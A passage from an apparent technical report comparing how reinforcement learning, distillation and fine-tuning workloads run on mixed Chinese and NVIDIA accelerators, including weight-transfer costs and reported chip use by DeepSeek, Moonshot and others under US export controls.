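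The full training runs contradict that. At equal budgets, the mixed cluster trained 1.31 to 1.50 times as fast as H800s alone and 2.29 to 2.76 times as fast as H20s alone. The H20-only cluster therefore ran at about half the speed of the H800-only one, probably in large part because updates are hard to spread across many chips. Keeping the two stages in balance would have required about 63 of the 88 H20s to work on updates, leaving each with only a small share of the work between exchanges of data.

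The mixed cluster also gained less than the twofold improvement in the table. It spent 13.5% of its time sending new weights between the two kinds of chip, while a cluster of only H800s spent 1.9% on weight transfers. A cluster with 24 of each chip has too few H20s, since the costs above imply that three or four for every H800 would be better. In a test closer to that ratio, a 32-chip cluster costing $86.64 an hour (which works out at 8 H800s and 24 H20s) was about as fast as 24 H800s costing $126.72, a saving of 32%.

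Similarly, in WEAVE's tests of three workloads, each round took 7–11% longer with rollouts on H20s and updates on H800s than in an idealised version that used only H800s and had no network delay.

These results may not hold for the largest models. Yan and colleagues used dense models with grouped-query attention, which suits the H20, while DeepSeek's latent attention favours the H800. In the serving tests of DeepSeek-R1, an H100 server decoded 3.9 times as fast as an H20 server, though with shorter prompts. If an H800 performs like an H100 and costs 2.85 times as much as an H20, it would generate about 37% more tokens per dollar, and the H20 would be the worse choice for both stages.

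### Tasks with many turns

The number of turns in a task can also change which chip is faster. In Gao and colleagues' equal-cost test, the H800s were up to 1.89 times as fast as the H20s on the game FrozenLake, which takes 20 to 100 turns, but slower on maths tasks with fewer than five turns.

Software work, like the game, takes many turns. SWE-bench, in which a model fixes real bugs, takes 30 to 50 turns per task. H20s are therefore better suited to reinforcement learning on maths than to training coding agents, which is an increasingly important use of these methods.

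Gao and colleagues also compared three groups of rollout chips on a mixture of tasks: 72 H800s, 208 H20s, and 64 H800s with 24 H20s. The groups cost about the same, and each was paired with another 32 H800s for updates. The mixed group completed rounds 1.12 to 1.37 times as fast as the H800s alone and 1.30 to 1.68 times as fast as the H20s alone, which were the slowest. H20s made up only 12% of the mixed group's cost. The researchers tested just one mixture, so another ratio might do better, but their result suggests that H20s are more useful as an addition to a rollout cluster than as its basis.

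Another option is to split the work of generating each reply between chips, with H800s doing prefill and H20s doing decode. Compared with running both phases on the same chips, this made rollouts 3–5% faster for a dense model with 32 billion parameters and 11–21% faster for an MoE model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active.

Faster generation helps less when other work takes up much of each training round. In one software-engineering setup, Gao and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 32 H800s, and each round took 366 seconds on average. Generation took 54% of that time, the update 23%, and starting the environments 15%. If generation took 1.89 times as long, the largest gap between H20s and H800s on FrozenLake, each round would take about 48% longer.

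Environments can also fail, whatever chips the developer has. When some timed out, the average round time rose to 513 seconds. In production, timeouts occurred in about one round in ten. The team's software, RollArt, lets each task proceed separately and can start more tasks than it needs, so that slow environments don't hold up the rest.

Alibaba also used RollArt at a much larger scale, training an MoE model with hundreds of billions of parameters for its coding product Qoder. The run lasted a week on more than 3,000 GPUs, with five GPUs generating rollouts for each one working on updates. Waiting for rollouts still took up to 62% of a round, and the longest round lasted 1.5 hours.

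With that split, roughly 2,500 of the chips generated rollouts and 500 did updates. A developer with a few strong chips and many weaker ones could use a similar arrangement, though more of the chips would have to go to rollouts if each one generated more slowly. Gao and colleagues do not report how many of the 3,000 were H20s or how long the same work would have taken on H800s alone.

### Chinese, older and interruptible chips

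In September 2026, Li and colleagues tried a more varied combination than H20s and H800s. They generated rollouts on H800s, Iluvatar BI-V150s and A910Xs (Huawei Ascend chips), and ran all the updates on H800s. Their scheduler, CadenceRL, deals with the problem of workloads changing during long rollouts. A chip might start with a large batch of short answers, which makes good use of each read of the weights, but as the easy tasks finish, it is left with a few long answers and large KV caches.

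CadenceRL moves unfinished answers between chips to prevent this. When a chip's memory is nearly full, the software removes the longest answer and fills the space with shorter ones. The long answer waits until another chip has room. Once the staleness limit stops new tasks from starting, the scheduler gathers the remaining long answers on the chips best suited to them, usually the H800s, and frees the other chips for the next version of the model. KV caches can't move between different types of chip, so the new chip has to repeat the prefill.

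CadenceRL generated up to 48% more tokens per second than the best alternative scheduler on the same chips. It also cut the 95th-percentile completion time, which only the slowest 5% of answers exceed, by up to 64%. These figures measure the effect of scheduling, not how a mixed group of chips compares with H800s alone.

Among the groups of accelerators that Li and colleagues tested with CadenceRL, the one with 16 A910Xs, 16 BI-V150s and no H800s generated the most tokens per dollar. At the prices they used, it cost $14.24 an hour, about as much as seven H800s. Adding H800s raised total output and shortened the longest rollouts, but made each token more expensive. All the tests on mixed groups used a model with only 8 billion parameters.

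Memory capacity mattered as well as bandwidth. Each copy of the model ran on a pair of chips, and a pair of A910Xs had 128 GB of memory while a pair of BI-V150s had 64 GB. In groups of one chip type, the slowest 5% of long answers spent at least 40% of their time waiting for memory space on the A910Xs and 81% on the BI-V150s. The specifications also did not fully predict speed. At a fixed batch size, the BI-V150s generated short answers faster than the A910Xs, although they have less than half the memory bandwidth.

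Not every older or cheaper chip is well suited to rollouts. *HetRL* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) combined 24 A100s, which date from 2020, with 24 L40Ss and 16 L4s, both mid-range NVIDIA chips. The L40S has 17% more arithmetic speed than the A100 but only 42% of its memory bandwidth. This gives it a ridge point of 424 and makes it strong in arithmetic relative to its bandwidth, the opposite of an H20. It is also poorly suited to large updates, because its links run at 64 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100.

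HetRL searches for a good way to assign each part of the job to these chips. It trained models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, on average 3.17 times as fast as other software on the same hardware. Much of that gain came from tests that simulated slow connections between distant data centres. With all the chips in one region, it was 1.5 to 2.1 times as fast in synchronous training and 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast in asynchronous training. The tests also limited answers to 1,024 tokens, far fewer than reasoning models often write, so they put little strain on memory for long contexts.

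Rollouts can also use chips that are available only some of the time. Cloud companies rent out spare chips at discounts of up to 90% but can take them back at any moment. Losing a chip during rollouts affects only the answers on that chip, which another chip can take over, whereas losing one in the middle of an update would stop every other chip working on that update.

Wu, Liu and colleagues built RLBoost, which generates answers on interruptible H100s. It saves answers token by token, so a replacement chip only has to run prefill on the text so far before continuing. A fixed group of H100s does all the updates. This group also generates answers for a while at the start of each round, so that it isn't idle while the other chips finish enough answers. Compared with using only the fixed group, RLBoost trained 1.51 to 1.97 times as fast and processed 28–49% more tokens per dollar.

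The method from Wu, Liu and colleagues would suit a developer whose accelerators are spread across several sites, as long as each site can hold one copy of the model and receive new weights in time. They didn't test it on older chips.

### Sending new weights

The weights are the largest data sent between the two groups. A model with a trillion parameters takes up 2 terabytes in BF16 and 1 terabyte in FP8. The table gives the time to send one copy over connections from these studies, assuming the job has a single connection and uses its full rated speed.

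| Connection | Speed (GB/s) | Time in BF16 | Time in FP8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Between H20 and H800 servers (Yan and colleagues) | 1.5 | 22 minutes | 11 minutes |
| Between clusters (Li and colleagues) | 2.5 | 13 minutes | 7 minutes |
| Ethernet between clusters (Gao and colleagues) | 25 | 80 seconds | 40 seconds |
| InfiniBand within a cluster (Gao and colleagues) | 50 | 40 seconds | 20 seconds |

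Real transfers fall well short of these speeds. Gao and colleagues needed 29.6 seconds to send a 32-billion-parameter model over Ethernet and 9.4 seconds over InfiniBand. At the same rates, a trillion-parameter model would take about 15 minutes over Ethernet and 5 minutes over InfiniBand. Large clusters can send models faster by using many connections at once. Eighty servers sending 25 GB/s each could in theory transfer the trillion-parameter model in one second.

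Sending too many copies is a bigger risk. A trillion-parameter model in BF16 needs at least 21 H20s, and an operator might use 32 to leave room for KV caches. A cluster of 2,560 H20s would then hold 80 copies. Sending each copy separately over a 25 GB/s connection would take an hour and 47 minutes in total, compared with 80 seconds for a single copy.

Some existing software wastes bandwidth by sending several copies of the model over the slow connection between the update chips and the rollout chips. In Yan and colleagues' mixed cluster, updating a model with 14 billion parameters took 113 seconds, long enough for a 1.5 GB/s connection to carry about six copies. In WEAVE, each update chip sends a different piece of the model to one rollout chip, and the rollout chips then share the pieces over fast links, so only one copy crosses the slow connection. Between eight H800s and eight H20s, this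 cut the transfer time for a 32-billion-parameter model from 30.7 seconds to 3.9.

A transfer also wastes less time if generation continues during it. In RollArt, the update chips write new weights to a store in the rollout cluster's main memory, and the rollout chips fetch them from there. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the two steps together took 157 seconds, but rollouts stopped for only 9.6 seconds. If both times grew in proportion to model size, transferring a trillion parameters would take about 80 minutes and stop rollouts for about five minutes. A developer would need faster connections, because the update chips could produce a newer version before the weights arrived.

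Pretraining is much less tolerant of slow connections than reinforcement learning. In the example based on DeepSeek-V3, two clusters would have had to exchange gradients about every 13 seconds. Reinforcement learning needs new weights only once per round, and a round took about six minutes in Gao and colleagues' small test and up to 1.5 hours in the Qoder run. A developer can therefore put rollouts in a different building, or even a different country, far more easily than it can split an ordinary pretraining run.

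### Numerical differences between chips

Two chips running identical weights can assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. Computers round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the sum. Rollout software is built to generate quickly and usually orders its calculations differently from training software. Different chips and number formats widen the difference in probabilities. An MoE model can magnify it, because a tiny change in the component that chooses experts can send a token to a different expert.

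These differences matter because the update depends on how likely the model was to produce each token. Chance fluctuations in the sampled answers push the parameters in different directions and mostly cancel out, but only if tokens appear as often as the training chips' probabilities imply. If a rollout chip gives an unusual token a probability of 0.1% while the training chip calculates 0.001%, the token appears 100 times as often as the training chip's figure implies, and the pushes no longer cancel. Every round then adds a bias in the same direction, which can slow learning or eventually make the model much worse.

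Long answers make the problem harder to correct. A developer can compare the two probabilities for each token:

correction = probability on the training chip ÷ probability on the rollout chip

For a whole answer, the correction is the product of the values for all its tokens. If each value differs from 1 by 0.1% in a random direction, the errors largely cancel, and the product for 10,000 tokens is typically off by about 10%. If they all differ in the same direction, the product is off by a factor of about 22,000. Developers therefore often correct each token separately and cap the correction so that a few extreme values can't dominate the update. They can also use the same number format for both stages, or record which experts the model used on the rollout chips and reuse them on the training chips.

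These remedies can reduce speed, especially on weaker chips. Storing weights in 8 or 4 bits makes rollouts faster and leaves more memory for KV caches, but it also makes the rollouts differ more from training in BF16. Sending weights in FP8 to halve the transfer time has the same drawback.

Using H20s and H800s together does not seem to harm training. Wu, Cao and colleagues trained models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters for about 60 rounds, using H20s for rollouts and H800s for updates. Average scores stayed within measurement noise of those from an H800-only cluster. As a precaution, WEAVE moves unfinished answers only between chips of the same type to avoid variation caused by hardware.

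There is less evidence for mixtures of chips from different companies. CadenceRL can start an answer on a Huawei or Iluvatar chip and finish it on an H800, so a single answer can contain tokens from several types of hardware. Li and colleagues found that average scores over 30 rounds were nearly the same with CadenceRL as with five other schedulers. But they left one of those five out of their tests on mixed hardware because it is designed for identical chips. The score comparison therefore probably used only H800s, in which case it could not have detected a mismatch between the companies' chips.

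## Distillation and fine-tuning

A developer that has a strong reasoning model, or can pay to use one, can get a smaller model to reason well without repeating the strong model's reinforcement learning. In distillation, the developer trains the smaller model (the student) on outputs from the strong one (the teacher). The simplest version is ordinary fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a small, chosen set of texts.

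Distillation involves two workloads, which can run on different chips in different places. Generating the teacher model's outputs is the same kind of work as serving a model to users, except that no user is waiting for a response. Training the student model on those outputs depends on arithmetic speed, as pretraining does, but takes days instead of months.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) documents an example of distillation. DeepSeek collected 804,745 texts averaging 5,355 tokens, or about 4.3 billion tokens in total. Three-quarters were solutions to maths and coding problems. The company then used the texts to fine-tune six existing models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters.

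### Generating the teacher's text

When no user is waiting, an operator can generate as many replies at once as the chip's memory can hold. At Ant Group's best serving rate for DeepSeek-R1, 714 tokens a second per H20, generating 4.3 billion tokens would take 70 H20-days (one H20-day is one chip running for a day).

The actual job was larger, because DeepSeek generated several answers to each reasoning problem and kept only the correct ones. It reports using 5,000 H800-hours, or 208 H800-days, to create the data. If an H800 is 3.9 times as fast as an H20 at decoding DeepSeek-R1, as an H100 was in the serving tests, the same work would take about 810 H20-days.

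This job needs almost no bandwidth between sites. At four bytes per token, the whole dataset is 17 GB, which takes 11 seconds to send over a 1.5 GB/s connection. The teacher can therefore run on older chips in another city, or on serving chips at quiet times of day. Patel and AJ (2025) reported in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning* that at least one AI lab was already generating training data on underused serving clusters.

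A developer can also buy the text, which is then generated on someone else's chips. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) puts the cost at about $300 for 31,600 reasoning traces from DeepSeek's paid service. At that price, 804,745 traces would cost about $7,600, before discarding any wrong answers. The buyer's supply of accelerators doesn't limit the generation step, although a US crackdown on distillation from American models might.

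### Training the student

One of DeepSeek's students was Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B. By the rule of thumb for training, one pass over the data takes:

6 × 32 × 10⁹ × 4.31 × 10⁹ ≈ 8.3 × 10²⁰ FLOP

DeepSeek made two or three passes over the data. The table compares this fine-tuning with pretraining the same student on 14.8 trillion tokens, the number used to pretrain DeepSeek-V3. Both estimates assume that H20s reach 35% of their BF16 peak.

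| Job | Tokens processed | FLOP | H20-days | Time on 64 H20s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, two passes | 8.6 billion | 1.7 × 10²¹ | 370 | 6 days |
| Fine-tuning, three passes | 12.9 billion | 2.5 × 10²¹ | 555 | 9 days |
| Pretraining | 14.8 trillion | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 635,000 | 27 years |

The H20 is no better at this than at pretraining. H800s would need only 83 chip-days for three passes. But the job is so small that the difference hardly matters. At $2 an hour for an H800 and about $0.70 for an H20, the run costs about $4,000 on H800s and $9,300 on H20s.

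Published runs support the estimates. In *Reasoning with OmniThought* (2025), fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter model for five passes over a different set of reasoning traces took about 140 hours on 64 A800s, or about 790 H20-days at equal utilization. By comparison, *Olmo 3* (2025) puts the cost of developing an open 32-billion-parameter model at $2.75 million, at $2 per H100-hour. That is 1.4 million H100-hours, or about 380,000 H20-days, most of it for pretraining.

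Generating the data can take more computing power than training on it. Guha and colleagues used 22,000 H100-hours to generate 1.2 million traces and used 25,000 A100-hours to train a student model with 7 billion parameters. An H100 is 3.2 times as fast as an A100 at arithmetic, so the training was equivalent to about 7,900 H100-hours. However, a developer can reuse the traces to train many students, as DeepSeek did.

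Memory sets the minimum number of chips needed for training. At 16 bytes per parameter, a 32-billion-parameter student takes up 512 GB before counting activations, which fits on six H20s or seven H800s. One server with eight H20s could finish three passes over the training data in about ten weeks, with all traffic between chips on its fast internal links. Batch size constrains larger clusters. DeepSeek's batches held 64 texts each, so a developer using more than 64 chips would have to split individual texts across chips or change the batch size.

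Developers can save memory by freezing the model's weights and training only small added matrices, called adapters. The frozen weights need no gradients or optimizer statistics, so the 32-billion-parameter model takes up about 64 GB and fits on one H20. The arithmetic falls by only about a third, because the chips still run the forward pass and carry gradients back through the layers.

Fine-tuning can also make a model cheaper to serve on older chips. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a method that trains the model to tolerate expert weights stored in FP4. During training, the chips round these weights to FP4, convert them back to FP8 without further loss, and calculate in FP8. The method needs no FP4 circuits, so Hopper chips can run it.

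### Learning from the teacher's probabilities

Sampled text records only the token picked at each position, while the teacher's probabilities also show which alternatives were nearly as likely. A student that learns to match those probabilities gets more information from each position, but the developer has to store and move far more data.

The next table gives the amounts of data for DeepSeek's 4.3 billion tokens, assuming a vocabulary of 100,000 and two bytes per number. A model's output layer calculates the probabilities from a hidden state, which is a list of 7,168 numbers in DeepSeek-V3.

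| What the student receives | Bytes per token | Total | Time at 1.5 GB/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 | 17 GB | 11 seconds |
| 32 highest probabilities, with their tokens | 192 | 0.8 TB | 9 minutes |
| Final hidden state | 14,336 | 62 TB | 11 hours |
| All probabilities | 200,000 | 862 TB | 6.7 days |

Sending only the highest probabilities often loses little. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that in successful runs, teacher and student converged on a small set of tokens that held 97–99% of the probability. Software can select either the teacher's most likely tokens or the student's, depending on how it measures the difference between the two models, according to Hugging Face's *distilling 100b models 40x faster with trl*.

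Text generated by the teacher also contains few of the mistakes that a student makes, so the student gets little practice recovering from them. On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student generate the answers and the teacher score every token. The hardware then has to run much the same loop as in reinforcement learning.

When the student writes the answers and the teacher only scores them, the teacher's work changes from decode to prefill, because it can process a finished answer all at once. At Ant Group's rates, an H20 server running DeepSeek-R1 reads text 2.9 times as fast as it writes it. The slow, token-by-token writing is left to the student, which is usually much smaller. H20s could handle that part well if the student's attention mechanism suits them, with H800s scoring the answers and updating the student.

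Scoring the student's output can take up a small part of training time. In *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a training step took 868 seconds with one 4-billion-parameter teacher. Replacing that teacher with three models totaling 16 billion parameters increased the time to 1,043 seconds, only 20% more, because most of each step was spent generating the student's output.

On-policy distillation can also need far less chip time than reinforcement learning, because the student model gets feedback on each token instead of one score per answer. Alibaba's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) compares the two methods starting from the same 8-billion-parameter model. Distillation took 1,800 GPU-hours and reinforcement learning took 17,920, and the distilled model scored higher. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* reports replicating the result at a fraction of the cost of reinforcement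 learning. These savings depend on already having a better model as the teacher.

Access to the teacher is a bigger obstacle than when training on sampled text. The teacher has to return probabilities for text that the student wrote, and a service that sells only finished replies doesn't provide these. The developer usually needs the teacher's weights and enough memory to run it.

DeepSeek had this problem on a large scale with V4, which it trained on-policy from more than ten specialised teachers. If each had 1.6 trillion parameters, at one byte per parameter, ten of them would fill the memory of 167 H20s. DeepSeek instead keeps the teachers in shared storage and loads each one when it is needed. Using only the probability of the token that the student chose would take almost no space, but *DeepSeek-V4* reports that this made training noisy and often unstable. DeepSeek therefore uses the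 teachers' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary, and saves space by storing the teachers' hidden states instead. The training chips recalculate the probabilities from these when needed, with examples sorted so that only one teacher's output layer is in memory at a time.

The teacher and student models don't need to share a cluster during distillation. *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes KDFlow, a program that runs them as separate systems and sends hidden states from one to the other.

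### Fine-tuning a 1.6-trillion-parameter model on Ascend chips

A student model with 32 billion parameters fits in one server, but updating every weight of a very large model is much harder. The Shenzhen Loop Area Institute updated all 1.6 trillion parameters of DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Huawei's Ascend 910C. Its report, *SLAI T-Rex* (2026), describes training the model to turn business problems, such as scheduling and transport, into mathematical problems that software can solve.

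With the open-source training recipe, MFU was only 11.67%. In a profile of the training, communication took 52.2% of device time, partly because memory was short. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model needs 25.6 terabytes before activations, while each Ascend processor has 64 GB. To make the model fit, the recipe split large matrices across four processors, which then had to keep combining their partial results. These exchanges, together with those for gradients and weights, made up 48% of the communication time, and transfers between pipeline stages made up another 37%.

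Exchanging data between experts was a major problem for DeepSeek on H800s, but it took only 14.5% of communication time on Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system, which has a fast network. The engineers decided against a version of DeepSeek's DualPipe schedule because it needed more memory than the processors had and would have hidden a delay that was already small. They instead chose a schedule that reduces idle time between pipeline stages, and split the attention matrices across two processors rather than four.

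They also moved the optimizer's data to the host computers' memory. This can free as many as 12 of the 16 bytes per parameter, but the data has to be brought back for every update. The software hides the delay by fetching the next block while the processor updates the current one.

The team also had to speed up the calculations themselves. Each training step launched 206,503 small programs, and 58% of them finished in under 20 microseconds, so starting them and moving their data wasted a lot of time. The team merged many of them into larger programs. The slowest operation, the backward pass of DeepSeek-V4's attention, spent most of its time moving data while the arithmetic units sat idle. An AI agent that the team built to rewrite such code made this operation about 1.2 times as fast, and one simpler operation nearly 12 times as fast.

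Together, these changes raised MFU to 34.22%. If that is a share of the 910C's rated BF16 peak, each chip's useful throughput rose from about 88 to 257 TFLOP/s, or from about a quarter to three-quarters of the 343 TFLOP/s DeepSeek got from each H800 when it pretrained V3. The models and number formats differ, but the gain from software is larger than the remaining gap.

The run is good evidence that Ascend chips can fully update a model of this size after heavy engineering, but much weaker evidence that they can pretrain one. The institute's "continued pretraining" stage started from DeepSeek's finished weights and taught the model about one field. According to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, the Shenzhen government said the cluster had at least 1,000 910C chips, and DeepSeek pretrained V4-Pro on over 32 trillion tokens.

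In its main test of stability, the institute fine-tuned the smaller DeepSeek-V4-Flash on 128 chips for 800 steps, with no skipped steps or invalid numbers. The run processed at most 840 million tokens, about 1/38,000 of V4-Pro's pretraining data, so it could not reveal faults that appear only after weeks on thousands of chips.

The institute also did not test the full reinforcement learning loop. It generated rollouts without updating the model from them, and left reinforcement learning for agents to future work.

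## What Chinese developers have run on which chips

Chinese developers have worked under US chip controls since 2022, so their choices are close to a natural experiment. If the hardware analysis is right, a company with several kinds of chip should keep its strongest for pretraining and reinforcement learning updates, and use H20s for serving and some rollouts. The prediction for Huawei's Ascend 910C is less clear because, on paper, it is only slightly better suited to serving than to training.

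Developers rarely publish which chips they used, and any that used banned chips have good reason not to. The table therefore shows who made each claim. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, makes the Kimi models.

| Developer | Work | Chips | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Pretraining V3 | H800 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek | Training a successor to R1 in 2025 | Ascend (failed), then NVIDIA | Unnamed sources |
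| DeepSeek | Part of V4-Flash's training | Ascend | Huawei |
| DeepSeek | Training a model due in early 2026 | NVIDIA Blackwell | A US official, unnamed sources |
| DeepSeek | Serving V4 | Ascend | DeepSeek, Huawei |
| Ant Group | Serving R1 | H20 | Ant Group |
| China Telecom | Pretraining TeleChat3 | Ascend | China Telecom |
| Moonshot | Developing Kimi K3 | NVIDIA chips abroad | A US official, unnamed sources |

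The evidence that developers train on banned chips comes from US officials, who have an interest in tighter enforcement, and from anonymous sources in news reports.

### DeepSeek's failed training run on Ascend chips

insideHPC's *DeepSeek Model Delay Forces Use of NVIDIA GPUs* summarises a Financial Times report, based on three unnamed sources, that Chinese officials encouraged DeepSeek to switch from NVIDIA chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after it released R1 in January 2025. According to the report, DeepSeek tried to train R1's successor, R2, on Ascend chips but ran into persistent technical problems. Huawei sent engineers to work on site, but the run never succeeded. DeepSeek then trained on NVIDIA chips and used Huawei's for inference. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* adds that these problems pushed the launch back from May.

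DeepSeek ended up dividing its work much as one would expect of a company with one strong and one weak type of chip. But the sources blamed unstable processors, slower links between chips and inferior software rather than slow arithmetic. Of these, only the slower links are a matter of specifications.

DeepSeek later worked out how much link bandwidth an MoE model needs. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, a chip running V4-Pro can exchange data between experts while it computes, without waiting, if it performs no more than 6,144 FLOP in the time its links take to carry one byte. For V4-Flash, which has smaller experts, the same formula gives 4,096. A 910C on Huawei's CloudMatrix network performs about 1,400 FLOP per byte, well within both limits. On a standard 64 GB/s connection it performs about 11,750, so it would have to wait for data. Slow links could therefore have held up a run on ordinary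 Ascend servers, but need not on a CloudMatrix system.

Engineers can often fix instability and poor software without changing the chip, as China Telecom's engineers did for TeleChat3. NVIDIA also had a head start with DeepSeek. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House China committee, wrote in a January 2026 letter that NVIDIA had given DeepSeek technical support that helped it get more out of its H800s. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Worked to ‘Co-Design’ DeepSeek Model, US Lawmaker Says* (2026) reports that the letter cited records of this work. DeepSeek was therefore comparing a new platform with one it had already tuned with NVIDIA's help.

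Unstable chips do more harm in training than in serving, because one failure can stop a whole training run. A company would therefore move serving to Ascend chips first, even if they were as fast as H100s.

The sources did not mention that the 910C also lacks native support for FP8, which DeepSeek used to train V3. The H800's peak throughput is 1.3 times the 910C's when both chips use BF16, but 2.6 times when the H800 uses FP8 and the 910C uses BF16. DeepSeek seems to have planned for later hardware. It said it trained V3.1, released in 2025, with a variant of FP8 designed for the next generation of Chinese chips.

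It is also unclear which stage of R2's training failed. DeepSeek made R1 by applying reinforcement learning to V3's base model. If it planned to make R2 the same way, the failure may have happened during reinforcement learning, not pretraining. That would be evidence against the idea that reinforcement learning moves easily to weaker chips, at least for the stage that updates the model's weights.

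### The chips behind DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on April 24, 2026. Hours later, Huawei said that part of the training of V4-Flash, the smaller of the two V4 models, had run on its chips, as Baptista reported for Reuters that day. DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used NVIDIA chips, as it had for V3 and R1. Baptista, Wang and Che (2026) note in a longer article, *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips*, that DeepSeek has acknowledged using NVIDIA chips but has not said whether any were under an export ban.

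Huawei's statement covers a small part of the training. V4-Flash has 13 billion active parameters, and DeepSeek trained it on 32 trillion tokens. By the rule of thumb, that took about 2.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP. V4-Pro, with 49 billion active parameters and 33 trillion tokens, took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Flash accounts for about a fifth of the pretraining compute for the two models. Ascend chips did at most part of that fifth, and possibly none, because by "training" Huawei may have meant post-training.

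US officials and unnamed sources give a different account. In December 2025, The Information reported that DeepSeek was developing a model on smuggled Blackwells, according to Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025). The Information's unnamed sources said companies installed the chips in data centres abroad, waited until they had passed inspection, then dismantled them and shipped them to China. In February 2026 a senior Trump administration official told Reuters that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells, probably at its data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how the government knew this or how DeepSeek got the chips, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek trained AI model on Nvidia's best chip despite US ban* (2026), but expected the model as soon as the following week. V4 appeared two months later, so it is probably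 the model the official meant.

The amount of computation in V4-Pro's pretraining does not show which of these accounts is right. The next table estimates how long that pretraining would take on three clusters. The H800 rate is the one DeepSeek achieved with V3, the GB300 rate is NVIDIA's own measurement with V3, and the 910C rate comes from the *SLAI T-Rex* fine-tuning run.

| Cluster | Useful TFLOP/s per chip | Days for V4-Pro |
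|---|---|---|
| 2,048 H800s | 343 | 160 |
| 8,192 Ascend 910Cs | 257 | 53 |
| 2,048 GB300s | 1,233 | 44 |

DeepSeek could have used any of the three, though the Ascend chips would have had to sustain their rate on a larger cluster and for much longer. If DeepSeek used smuggled Blackwells, about 2,000 would have been enough, which is not an implausible number.

DeepSeek's software suggests that much of V4's training ran on NVIDIA chips, but doesn't indicate whether they were Blackwells. DeepSeek built V4's training software on V3's, which ran on H800s. The company's published code for exchanging data between experts uses CUDA, NVIDIA's programming platform. Quartz (2026) describes the division of V4's training between Huawei and NVIDIA chips as unknown.

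The evidence about serving is firmer. DeepSeek said it had finished adapting V4 for inference on Ascend, according to Hangzhou government's *DeepSeek unveils AI model for domestic chips in symbolic break* (2026). Reuters had reported in February that DeepSeek gave Huawei early access to the model and withheld it from US chipmakers. DeepSeek also tested a faster way of exchanging data between experts on both NVIDIA and Ascend chips. It processes the experts in small groups, sending the data for one group while the chips compute another. Compared with less integrated software, ordinary inference ran 1.5 to 1.73 times as fast, and work that needs quick responses, such as rollouts, ran up to 1.96 times as fast. DeepSeek may therefore intend to generate rollouts on Ascend chips too.

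Even so, a chip shortage limited how widely DeepSeek could serve V4-Pro. It charged up to 12 times as much for Pro as for Flash and blamed a shortage of high-end computing capacity. Pro uses only 3.8 times as many parameters per token, so the extra computation accounts for less than a third of that ratio. DeepSeek said the price could fall sharply once Huawei's Ascend 950 systems arrived in large numbers in the second half of the year. Chow and Chen report the same limit on V4's output in *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. Moving inference to Chinese chips did not end the shortage, because Huawei could not yet supply enough of them.

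### Training and serving abroad

Moonshot is the best-documented example of a Chinese developer that trains its models abroad. It rents computing power there, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026), which is based on Reuters' reporting. *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (Cornelißen, 2026) cites a report in The Information that NVIDIA chips outside China were decisive in developing Moonshot's Kimi K3.

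In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, alleged that Moonshot had acquired servers with GB300s and had also used GB300s in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". The word "likely" means that he was inferring what Moonshot did with the chips. ChinaTechNews.com's *Moonshot used banned Nvidia chips for Kimi K3* (2026) reports that Moonshot and NVIDIA did not respond to requests for comment.

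When the US extended its controls to remote access in November, Moonshot dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwells in an Indonesian data centre that week, according to The Information's *China’s Moonshot AI Scraps $150 Million Deal to Access Nvidia Chips*. At the end-of-October rental price of $7.72 an hour, $150 million would pay for about 2,200 B300s for a year. That is enough to pretrain a model like V4-Pro about six times at 35% MFU, whether or not Moonshot planned to use them for training.

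Moonshot's search for capacity in Europe suggests that it would use foreign Blackwells to serve users as well as to train models, rather than leave all serving to weaker chips at home. CNBC reported in November that the company was negotiating with at least one European data centre for clusters of 8,000 or more GPUs. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot wanted them mainly for inference, though it also asked about training. At NVIDIA's measured rate for GB300s, a cluster that size could pretrain V4-Pro in about 11 days. Using it for serving also makes economic sense, because the newest rack-scale systems produce tokens at far lower cost than Hopper chips. If Moonshot does serve users from overseas clusters, losing access to them would affect those users as well as its next model.

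Moonshot may have used leading-edge chips inside China too. Financing documents seen by Bloomberg describe an August deal in which Moonshot rented 32 servers with B300s in Qingyang, in western China, for $64.8 million. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents and says it has no business relationship with the servers' owner. At the usual eight chips per server, the deal covers 256 chips. They would take about 500 days to pretrain V4-Pro at 35% MFU, so they would be more useful for experiments, reinforcement learning or serving.

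Reports give less detail about other companies. The New York Times reported that Speedmatrix ran NVIDIA chips for Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). This shows Alibaba using chips abroad, but not necessarily for training. The idea that Chinese developers train models abroad and serve them at home therefore combines evidence about different companies: Moonshot's foreign clusters, Ant Group's H20s and DeepSeek's use of Ascend.

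### The delays reported in November 2026

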